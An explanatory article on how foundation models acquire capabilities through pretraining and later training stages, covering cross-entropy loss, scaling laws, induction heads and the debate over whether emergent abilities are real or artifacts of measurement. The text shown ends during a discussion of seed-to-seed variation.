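# How pretraining and adaptation give foundation models their capabilities, and how to explain it

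## Foundation models, training and adaptation

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains once on broad data and then fits to many different uses. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) because they wanted a word for something useful but unfinished, a common base from which people build other systems. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest phase of training. Adaptation is anything a developer or user does afterwards to fit the model to a use. The base model is the pretrained model before any adaptation.

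A base model acquires capabilities such as translation and arithmetic while learning to predict text, without anyone writing rules for them. A capability here means a task the model can do on inputs it has not seen, under stated test conditions. Bommasani and colleagues call acquiring capabilities this way "emergence", meaning that the behaviour is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". Later writers often reserve the word for capabilities whose scores rise sharply.

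### Prediction, loss and perplexity

Text reaches a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Their 16 billion words of web text came to about 23 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the tokens so far. After "I really like", it might assign a probability of 0.125 to "chocolate" and 0.2 to "it", and spread the rest over thousands of alternatives. The right answer is the token that comes next in the text, so no one has to label the data.

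The score for this exercise is the cross-entropy loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model gave probability 1/2 to "really" after "I", then 1/4 to "like", then 1/8 to "chocolate", the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities would be 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the loss would be their average, 1.39. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which here is 4. This means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

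Real differences between models look tiny on this scale. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The figures, as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), include about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to perplexities of roughly 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

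A loss is hard to interpret without knowing the text it was measured on and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). OpenAI measured its models on held-out text (text kept out of training) from its own codebase, so its numbers aren't comparable with losses on ordinary prose. Even losses within OpenAI's own series may not be comparable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger TheZvi (2026) relays a worry that the curve may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

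### Gradient descent, seeds and checkpoints

A network's parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers that determine its output. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. They start out random, and gradient descent improves them in small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of text, computes the model's predictions and the loss, and calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss. It then moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. If the loss rises at a rate of 0.2 per unit of some weight, and the step size is 0.01, that weight goes down by 0.002. Kaplan and colleagues typically ran 250,000 such steps on batches of about half a million tokens each. The program adjusts the weights using only the next-token loss, without reference to any capability.

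A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Two runs with the same recipe but different seeds end with different weights and sometimes noticeably different scores, so a surprising result from one seed is weak evidence about the recipe. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) dealt with this in a set of translation experiments by training with several seeds and taking the median.

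A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Checkpoints make it possible to study a run afterward or restart it from the middle. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) illustrates what a faithful restart requires. It resumed training a one-billion-parameter model from OLMo, a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, at step 1,907,359. It loaded the optimizer's state (running averages of past gradients) along with the weights, and fed in 576 data files in the order that seed 42 produces. It saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates, and every 200 steps in the later reinforcement-learning stages. A change that takes 300 updates can fall entirely between two checkpoints 1,000 updates apart, and will then look instantaneous.

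### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, which is the model's internal state for that position in the text. Researchers call this state the residual stream. It passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in.

Every layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information between positions. At the current token, a head computes a query and compares it with a key at that position and each earlier one. It turns the matches into weights that sum to one, then uses them to average information from those positions. In "Anna lost her keys, so she", a head might carry information about Anna to the position of "she". The second part, the feed-forward layer, transforms the information at each position separately. After the last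 layer, the network converts the final state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

A standard transformer has about 12 × (number of layers) × (width of the internal state)² parameters, leaving out the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. For the largest GPT-2, with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, this gives 1.47 billion, of which a third are in the attention heads and two thirds in the feed-forward layers. Kaplan and colleagues found that at a fixed size, a model's shape, such as its depth and width, hardly affects its loss, so loss is a poor guide to how a network is organised inside. For example, the loss of a model with 6 very wide layers was within 3% of the 48-layer model's.

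### The stages a current model passes through

Companies rarely publish the full training sequence for their strongest models. The best public example is the Allen Institute's open family of models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters (7B and 32B). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the family with all data and intermediate checkpoints.

| Stage | Material in Olmo 3 | What it changes |
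|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web text, academic papers and other broad data | Builds general prediction, and with it language, facts and many basic skills |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens chosen for code, maths and general-knowledge questions | Strengthens selected skills and prepares for later stages |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion (7B) or 100 billion (32B) tokens, with many long documents | Extends usable input to about 65,000 tokens |
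| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with example responses | Trains the model to imitate those responses, again by next-token prediction |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of better and worse responses | Makes the better kind more probable |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own attempts, with a score for each | Makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more probable |
| Prompting | Instructions or examples in the input | Changes the output but none of the weights |

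The base stages took about 47 of the 32B model's 56 days of training, and the nine days of later training included repeated runs with different settings. Preference tuning here means direct preference optimization (DPO). The reinforcement learning is mostly RLVR, in which a program checks whether the answer is right. Some users and companies fine-tune a finished model further with methods that need less compute, such as LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them.

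The order of training stages after pretraining varies between models. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 7B went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5 8B went through reinforcement learning before DPO. The RL-Zero branch of Olmo 3 skips supervised fine-tuning and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Ettinger and colleagues built it because most such experiments start from models with undisclosed training data, which makes it hard to rule out that the data already contained the test questions.

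Mid-training is the newest and least settled stage. *OctoThinker* (2025) repeats a report that the term first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term still has no standard definition. Its working definition is any phase between pretraining and post-training (the usual name for the fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning stages) that uses less data than pretraining but more than post-training.

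This makes it hard to tell which stage of training produced a skill. Ettinger and colleagues, like most developers, count mid-training as part of making the base model, and their mid-training data deliberately includes instructions and worked reasoning. If a base model already has a skill, that skill may have come from trillions of tokens of ordinary text or from a day and a half of training on specialised data near the end.

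*How2Everything* (2026) tests whether models can write sound how-to procedures. OLMo 2 7B scored 10.4 at the end of pretraining, 22.3 after mid-training and 27.4 after post-training. The 1B model rose from 1.6 to 6.4, then fell to 6.0. Most of the gains came from mid-training, but anyone who compared only the pretrained and finished models would credit them to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

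Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of any training done after the base model is finished. Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, makes this point about reinforcement learning in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively.

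### How loss falls with scale

In pretraining, loss falls with scale along a regular curve. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu showed this for machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained models on subsets of a dataset, each about twice the size of the last, and found that error was proportional to the amount of data raised to a fixed negative exponent, a relationship known as a power law. For word-level language models the exponent was about −0.066, so doubling the data cut the loss by about 4%. Two quite different network designs gave almost the same exponent. Theory had mostly predicted −0.5 or −1, and the difference remained unexplained.

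The power law covered only the middle of the curve. With too little data, a model did no better than guessing, and the group expected a floor of irreducible error at the far end. They also reported that models with badly chosen optimizer settings or starting weights could stay stuck at guessing level even with enough data to be on the power law, so a sudden change in performance can come from a fault in the training set-up.

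Kaplan and colleagues carried the work over to transformers, with models from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Their three basic formulas give the loss L when only one resource is the bottleneck:

- model size, N parameters: L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076
- data, D tokens: L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095
- compute, C petaflop-days, spent in the best way: L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

The first formula gives a loss of 3.27 at 15 million parameters, 2.74 at 150 million and 2.30 at 1.5 billion, or perplexities of about 26, 16 and 10. Each tenfold increase in size reduces the loss by 16%. Halving the loss by size alone would require a model roughly 9,000 times larger. The constants depend on the tokenizer and the text, so the numbers do not carry over to other models. The curve must also level off before reaching zero.

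A related formula describes the loss during a single training run. After a short initial phase, the loss is the size term above plus (2,100 / S)^0.76, where S is the number of update steps, adjusted for batch size. This second term is about 0.31 after 10,000 steps and 0.05 after 100,000. The loss therefore follows one smooth curve across models of different sizes and another over the training of each model.

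Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 conclusion that extra compute should go mainly into larger models has held up less well. A 2022 study, known as Chinchilla, estimated that the best use of compute was roughly 20 training tokens per parameter. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes recent systems that use hundreds or thousands, because a smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to run. Olmo 3 7B was trained on more than 800 tokens per parameter.

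### Jumps with scale and jumps during training

These formulas describe smooth curves, but scores on particular tasks often jump suddenly. Ettinger and colleagues, for instance, had to build substitute measures for their small trial models because such models score no better than chance on some tasks.

A jump with scale is a sharp rise in a score between a smaller and a larger model. The standard example is in-context learning, which means doing a task from examples in the prompt. Bommasani and colleagues say that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, made this possible, in contrast to GPT-2, with 1.5 billion, and that GPT-3's designers had not anticipated it. A jump during training is a sharp rise within one training run, and seeing it requires testing successive checkpoints. An emergent capability, in the narrower sense, is one that shows either kind of jump.

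People easily confuse effects of model size with changes that happen during training. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory of language models, lists in-context learning and sudden "aha moments" during training together as phenomena that do not appear in smaller models. But an aha moment happens while a single model is being trained. To show that it also depends on size, one would have to train smaller models in the same way and find that it never happens.

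The OLMo 2 scores in *How2Everything* look like a jump when only two model sizes are compared, but like a gradual climb when one model is followed through pretraining. At the end of pretraining, the 1B model scored 1.6 and the 7B model scored 10.4, more than six times as high. During the 7B run, the score rose fastest at first, from 0.1 at step 9,000 to 2.6 at step 46,000, 4.7 at 93,000, 7.1 at 187,000 and 10.4 at the end, around step 929,000. The later rise to 22.3 was abrupt, but it came when the developers changed the data, so the new data is the first explanation to consider.

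A sudden jump in a skill during training can also produce a jump across model sizes. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach a given loss in fewer steps. Suppose a skill appears suddenly in every run, but later in smaller models. If every run stops at the same step, after the large models have learned the skill but before the small ones have, final scores will jump with model size. Training the small models for longer would then remove the jump. If it didn't, size itself would be the better explanation.

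Charts that plot model performance against release date don't separate the causes of improvement. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted OpenAI's published losses and found that they fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year after that. Larger models, more data and better methods could all have contributed to the faster decline. Raschka wanted to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would at least help distinguish bigger training runs from better ones.

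## What counts as explaining a capability

Suppose a letter contains the phrase "account 7351" and, a page later, breaks off after the word "account". A language model will usually continue with 7351. It can do the same with random strings it has never met, so it isn't recalling a memorised answer. Asked why the model can do this, a researcher might give any of four kinds of answer:

- a law, which relates overall quantities such as batch size and the training step at which the skill appears
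- an account of the learning process, which gives the reason gradient descent builds the skill at all
- a mechanism, which describes the parts of the trained network that do the copying
- a data origin, which identifies the training texts that taught the skill

All four can be true at once, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

### Four explanations of copying a number

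The mechanism is the best understood. An induction head is an attention head that takes information at the second "account" mainly from the token that followed the first, and makes that token more likely to come next. It normally depends on a head in an earlier layer that marks each position with the preceding token. The position of 7351 is then marked "account", and the induction head can match that mark to the current token. To find such heads, researchers give a model a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of it, and measure how much of a head's attention at each token in the copy goes to the token that followed its match in the original. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires explanations of this kind to refer to real parts of the network, cover the process from end to end, and be open to refutation.

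Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a law for when these heads appear. They trained small models on a billion tokens of web text, varying the batch size B (sequences per update) and the context size C (tokens per sequence). The number of updates before induction heads appeared was roughly

U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

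With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 128 sequences, it gives about 1,300 updates but 170 million tokens, so larger batches need fewer steps but more text. Model size made no significant difference in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, so it would be wrong to explain when this skill appears by saying that the model got big enough.

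A plausible account of the learning process is that text repeats itself, so copying lowers the loss a little on almost any document and most batches push the weights in the same direction. In support of this, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, found that the training samples that most helped induction heads form were spread evenly through training, with no cluster at the moment of the jump. There are several competing theories about why a steady push would produce a sudden jump.

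Chen and colleagues also looked for the training data behind a head's behaviour in Pythia, a family of open models. They used influence functions, which estimate how a result would change if one training sample counted slightly more. Researchers usually apply these to a model's loss, but Chen and colleagues applied them to the behaviour of a single attention head, using only that head's weights. The most influential samples were highly repetitive, including XML with recurring tags, LaTeX, database rows, and a repeated nonsense string. The top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total influence.

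### Testing an explanation

A good explanation predicts training runs that played no part in producing it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) holds that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities, and a formula with three constants that covers dozens of runs does that. But a formula can summarise past runs well and fail on the next one. The law for induction heads has a correlation of 0.986 with the observed points and fits well across three random seeds. Over such a wide range of settings, however, the correlation can be that high even when some individual predictions are far off. A harder test is to fix the constants, choose a new batch size and context size, and predict, before training starts, the step at which induction heads will form.

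Predicting capabilities before they emerge has become a stated aim of the field. COLM's *Scientific Understanding of Foundation Models* (2026), a workshop at the Conference on Language Modeling on 9 October 2026, started from the problem that researchers can observe that scaling works but cannot predict when capabilities will emerge. Its organisers wanted to go beyond demonstrating capabilities and explain them, through theory, controlled studies and better evaluation. They asked for laws and causal mechanisms, welcomed negative results and careful reproductions, and planned a panel on whether scaling laws are enough for predictive understanding. ICML's *Combining Theory and Benchmarks* (2026), a workshop held that July, made the similar complaint that benchmarks measure capabilities only after the fact.

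Changing the proposed cause should change the capability. Chen and colleagues retrained Pythia models with the original data order and seeds, but blocked learning from the most influential samples (at most 10% of the total) during the period when induction heads form. The heads formed later or more weakly. When the team duplicated those samples instead, the heads formed sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random samples had almost no effect.

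This is good evidence that repetitive text helps models learn the skill sooner. Chen and colleagues go further and call the samples necessary and sufficient, which seems too strong, because the altered models eventually reached about the same scores as the others. The samples mostly affected how early the heads formed.

An intervention can also change more than its target. In the same experiments, the models' use of long contexts improved or worsened along with the induction heads, which Chen and colleagues take as causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning. But repetitive text might improve each independently, and they acknowledge that there could be hidden common causes. Altering the heads' activity in a trained model, as in activation patching, is a more direct test.

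If an explanation includes everything that matters, those ingredients alone should reproduce the effect. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text from 10,000 meaningless tokens, controlling how often an earlier token came back (frequency) and how often the same token followed it again (reliability). Induction heads always formed when both were 0.9 and each token influenced the next, and never formed when both were 0.1. When neighbouring tokens had no influence on each other, the main measure detected no induction heads even with both at 0.9, though other measures detected some partial copying. Copying therefore needs neither grammar nor meaning. Two features of real language, a few very common words and distinct word categories, made a difference only in borderline cases.

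Finally, the evidence should rule out rival explanations. One rival is that models learn to copy once they have seen enough repeated pairs. Another experiment by Aoyama and colleagues, which used word-pair statistics from real text, included two datasets with the same number of repeated pairs (9% of tokens). Induction heads formed when the frequency was 0.1 and the reliability was 0.9, but not when the two values were swapped. The number of repetitions therefore can't be the whole explanation, and copying must also be likely to be correct when the model has a chance to do it.

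Another rival explanation, that a handful of special documents trigger the skill, is hard to reconcile with an experiment by Chen and colleagues. They blocked learning from a random 95% of samples during the critical period, and the induction score still rose.

Rival mechanistic explanations are especially hard to rule out, since structurally different circuits can carry out the same task. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines whether a behaviour has a unique mechanistic explanation. It describes a pragmatic fallback of accepting an explanation that predicts the behaviour or lets someone control it, even if another explanation would do as well. That is enough for many practical purposes, but not for claiming that a particular circuit is *the* reason for a capability.

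### Learning mechanics and its critics

Induction heads are an unusually simple case, and it is unclear whether a general theory could replace this sort of case-by-case work. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue that such a theory is emerging. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with the branches of physics that study motion. It would describe training through averages and totals rather than individual weights, and would be judged by its numerical predictions. They point out that researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss, so the obstacle is the complexity of training.

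They rest their case on five bodies of work:

- **Solvable cases.** A deep linear network is a network without its nonlinear steps. Under simplifying assumptions, theorists can solve its training exactly. It learns the strongest patterns in the data first, one after another.
- **Limits.** Very wide networks become simpler to analyse, much as a gas does when it has very many molecules. Depending on how the designer scales the output, training either leaves the internal features almost fixed or reshapes them.
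- **Empirical laws.** Besides the scaling laws for loss, there is a law for curvature. When each step of size η uses the whole dataset, the curvature of the loss in its sharpest direction typically climbs to about 2/η and stays there.
- **Training settings.** A method called μP adjusts learning rates and starting weights to a network's width. Developers can then find good settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one.
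- **Universal behaviour.** Different designs of image generator produce nearly identical images from the same random noise, which suggests that the details of the design matter less than one might expect.

Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to be the physics of deep learning, with mechanistic interpretability, the study of mechanisms inside trained networks, as its biology. Interpretability researchers would find a mechanism such as an induction head, and theorists would explain why training produces it. Induction heads have already prompted theoretical work of this kind. Theorists could also test assumptions that interpretability relies on, such as the assumption that a feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal state.

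*Quick Paper Review*, a critique of the paper, finds a stronger case for some theory than for a useful one. It argues that learning mechanics has mostly explained results that were already known. μP is the main exception, but experiments or simple toy models can produce similar rules. Deep learning engineers told the reviewer that such academic theories had not helped them with large language models. The review adds that learning mechanics isn't intended to recover the algorithm inside a particular network.

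Simon answered the charge of uselessness in *learning mechanics*, an interview by Imbue (an AI company that funds the research), by pointing out that large labs have whole teams studying how training settings should change with scale. He said they used μP heavily around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5. The paper itself claims less, saying that a theory of entire language models is a long way off and that "local theories" of particular parts should be useful first.

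Part of this disagreement is about what counts as theory. Simon explicitly broadens the term to include the labs' empirical scaling rules, and by that definition frontier labs use theory every day. If only derivations from first principles count, the critics are closer to the truth. Either way, the successes concern loss and the stability of training, and finding good settings for a large model doesn't explain why it can translate or add.

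One commenter on the review argued instead that if sophisticated theories of learning explain so little about frontier models, the missing part is probably a theory of data. The reviewer doubted that a theory of data would do any better. The number-copying experiments give the commenter some support, since whether induction heads formed depended largely on the statistics of the text. But batch size, a training choice, changed when they formed, so a theory of data alone would be incomplete. Simon and colleagues say that theories of learning and data are both necessary.

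Simon and colleagues also propose testing a theory by using it to calculate the exponents of scaling laws before measuring them, a test that would be hard to pass by accident. They say no theory can yet predict these exponents reliably in realistic settings, though recent work has made a start.

### When a jump counts as emergence

On a test of three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Many AI researchers would call this emergence. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that the scores alone don't justify the word.

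In the study of complex systems, a property is emergent when a system's parts have organised themselves so that a much shorter description predicts what the system will do. Engineers can predict how water flows from bulk quantities such as pressure, without tracking molecules. The change doesn't have to be sudden. Krakauer and colleagues list five signs of emergence, and expect at least some of them to be present:

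- adding more components produces a new internal organisation
- a rapid change, like a phase transition, produces one
- the system forms compressed internal representations and uses them
- it develops a new set of basic elements for encoding regularities
- it can apply what it acquired on one task to different tasks

A score could jump without any of these. The jump may come from the choice of metric, which is a separate dispute. It may also be like the change in a computer program that fails until someone writes its last loop and then works perfectly. Krakauer and colleagues add that language models take in enormous amounts of human knowledge, whereas a quartz crystal's electrical properties arise from simple atoms. Training may in effect have programmed the skill, in which case there is no need to call it emergent.

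Krakauer and colleagues treat OthelloGPT as a possible case. This transformer learned only from lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, and it formed an internal representation of the board. They note that a later study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and they see only weak evidence that the network uses it to predict moves. They find another study more promising. In it, a language model's loss fell sharply just as the model acquired a new internal structure for syntax, which also seemed to allow a simpler description of the model.

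To explain three-digit addition convincingly, researchers would first need to find a compact procedure, such as adding digits and carrying, in the 175-billion-parameter model but not in the smaller ones. The procedure should predict the model's answers, including its mistakes, and work on sums absent from the training data. Disabling it should remove the skill. Induction heads come closer to this standard because "find the earlier occurrence and copy what came next" is a very short description and holds for random strings.

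The criterion is weak because Krakauer and colleagues give no threshold for how short the description must be. One researcher might consider a board representation made of many heuristics compact enough, while another might not. The looser use of "emergent", for any capability whose score rises sharply, is easier to apply. It is also often what a developer needs, because a jump from 8% to 80% matters when deciding whether to release a model, even if nobody knows what changed inside it.

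## Checking whether a jump in performance is real

When a large model scores far above a smaller one, the models may really differ abruptly, or the test may have made a gradual change look abrupt. It is worth finding out which before looking for a cause. Five checks help:

| Check | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Score the same answers again with a continuous measure, such as one that gives partial credit | A jump produced by all-or-nothing marking |
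| Enlarge the test set | Small models that seem to score zero because the test is too short to catch rare successes |
| Add models of sizes between the two | A steady rise that looks steep because nobody measured the middle |
| Plot scores against pretraining loss as well as size | Longer training that passes for an effect of size |
| Repeat the training with several seeds at each size | A lucky or unlucky run |

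Rescoring old answers takes very little compute, but very few groups can afford to train a large model many times, so most published charts show one run per model size. Researchers developed these checks during a debate that began in 2022.

### The original claim

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a chart of score against model size, the score stays near chance up to some size and then climbs well above it, so extending the line from the small models would not predict the climb.

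Jumps in performance have appeared in several model families. GPT-3 began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters, and four- and five-digit numbers at 175 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models of 70 to 280 billion did much better. Some techniques showed the same pattern, such as asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering, which helped only at around 100 billion parameters.

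GPT-3's failure on one test had already misled people. Even at its largest size, the model could not reliably tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, and proposed a different design. Google's PaLM later passed the test at 540 billion parameters without that redesign.

Wei and colleagues recognized that these sizes could vary. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not, and they suggested better data as one possible reason. They also recognized that scoring could miss improvement. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, the loss on the correct answer fell as small models got larger, even while their scores stayed flat.

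They doubted that marking fully explained the jumps, because three tasks that required written answers still showed a jump under measures that gave partial credit. Many of their other examples were multiple-choice tests, where an answer can't be partly right.

### All-or-nothing marking

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the choice of measure could produce the jumps by itself. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. The chance p of getting a token right is then e^(−loss), which rises smoothly too. If an answer has L tokens and only a perfect answer counts, the chance of success is about p^L. For an answer of ten tokens:

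| Chance of getting each token right | Exact-match score | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

A model that improves from 0.5 to 0.8 makes less than half as many errors, but its exact-match score is still only 11%, and the next, smaller improvement triples that score.

A short test makes this worse. At p = 0.5, a test of 100 questions has a 91% chance of recording no successes, which would make the model look incapable. The test would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of recording at least one.

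Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match scores jumped when the answer had four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy also fell as answers got longer, roughly as p^L predicts.

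The same arithmetic makes GPT-3's improvement in three-digit addition look more gradual. If the answer has three digits and errors are independent, its scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% per digit, roughly doubling at each step. The last two models also differ thirteenfold in size, with no measurement in between.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent. A model could get every token right on half the questions and every token wrong on the rest. It would also have p = 0.5, but its exact-match score would be 50% rather than the 0.1% expected if errors were independent. Comparing the measured score with p^L is therefore a useful check, because a large gap means that the per-token average describes the model's behavior poorly.

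The group also looked at published results. BIG-Bench uses 39 preferred measures, and possible jumps appeared under at most five of them. In Wei's hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, more than 92% appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the model puts the most probability on the right option and 0 otherwise.

To find possible jumps automatically, Schaeffer and colleagues used an existing "emergence score". It divides the gap between a model family's best and worst results by the size of a typical step between neighbouring models (the square root of the median squared step). Results of 2, 3, 2, 3 and 63 give a score of 61, while 2, 17, 32, 47 and 62 give only 4. But short tests can distort the score, and if most of the small models score exactly zero, the typical step is zero and the formula divides by zero.

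"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" deliberately creates jumps by changing how performance is measured. In one experiment, the reconstruction errors of image networks fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the number of images with an error below a chosen cut-off jumped. In another, transformers improved steadily at classifying handwritten characters, but seemed to acquire the skill suddenly when they had to classify several images correctly to get any score.

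A jump may also appear real only because it was picked from many results. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, and with about 40 measures per task and about 10 model families, there are nearly 90,000 combinations, so some will show a jump by luck.

These results prove that a measure can create a jump and are strong evidence that one did so for GPT-3's arithmetic, but they don't prove that measures created every jump. The paper says that language models might still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further in an article by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, where he said the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully ruled out emergence.

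### Wei's replies

In the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied that exact match is often the right measure. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but it is still useless, and any partial credit for it would be arbitrary. Wei agreed that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it could predict a larger model's exact-match score, but had seen no substantial evidence that one could.

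This is a good argument that jumps matter, but it does not show that anything changed abruptly inside the model. The chance of getting each digit right may have risen gradually, in which case there may be no sudden internal change to look for.

Wei also describes a task that involved converting text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the loss itself had a large kink, so the jump can't come only from all-or-nothing marking. In some other cases, performance got worse over several model sizes before rising sharply. The p^L formula can't produce that initial drop if the chance of getting each token right keeps improving.

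Critics had also blamed the apparent jumps on the charts, which usually show model size on a logarithmic scale. Wei redrew GPT-3's arithmetic results on an ordinary scale, and the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there. Another objection was that any jump would become a slope if enough model sizes in between were tested. Wei accepted that this might be true, but pointed out that even then the rise could not be predicted from the flat part of the curve.

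### Plotting scores against loss

Longer training can make up for a model's smaller size, so Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted scores against pretraining loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints about every 43 billion tokens on 12 sets of questions.

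Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. When scores were plotted against training compute instead, the curves for different models no longer lined up on most tasks. So if two models differ in both size and loss, the difference in loss may be enough to explain a jump in performance between them.

On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of maths word problems.

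Du and colleagues then checked whether this threshold came from the scoring method. For MMLU and C-Eval, they measured a continuous quantity, the probability the model assigned to the correct option. This probability also stayed flat until about the same loss and then rose.

They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options, so lower is better. It did improve before the threshold, but this was misleading. On a four-option question, a model that always puts all its probability on A has an average Brier score of 1.5 if the correct answers are evenly spread, while a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model has learned anything about which answers go with which questions, so only scores below 0.75 show skill.

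When Schaeffer and colleagues scored LaMDA, a Google model family, with the Brier score, its jumps in performance on four tasks disappeared. Du and colleagues suspected that the published figures were Brier scores divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest model did better than guessing on those tasks, and the smaller models improved smoothly mostly because they came closer to giving every option equal probability.

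The probability of the correct answer can similarly mislead unless it is compared with the probabilities of the wrong answers. Wei and colleagues found that on three multiple-choice tasks, the loss improved for both correct and incorrect options as models grew, and the two diverged only at about the scale where accuracy rose. A continuous measure for a multiple-choice test therefore needs to capture how well the model distinguishes the correct option from the incorrect ones.

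Du and colleagues make a good case that some thresholds remain even with continuous measures. But they found that scores start to climb gradually at the threshold, rather than jumping from failure to success. The evidence also comes from only three long training runs. The 28 other models they trained, on up to 500 billion tokens each, all stayed near chance on the four harder tests.

The 2.2 threshold applies only to their text and tokenizer. Whether such thresholds can be used to predict the abilities of future models is a separate question.

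### One run or many

All of this work compared models of different sizes but paid little attention to the seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, first released in 2025, trained hundreds of models that differed only in their seeds. In the main experiment, they trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote each answer backwards, with hints that marked the positions of the digits.

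At the smallest sizes, every model failed on the longer numbers. At many larger sizes, the runs split into a low-scoring group and a high-scoring group, with few in between. As models grew, more runs were in the high-scoring group.

The most common score jumped at a particular size, much as in a published chart of an emergent ability. The average over all runs and the share of runs that scored above 20% both rose more evenly. The main exception was a sharp change between two and three layers.

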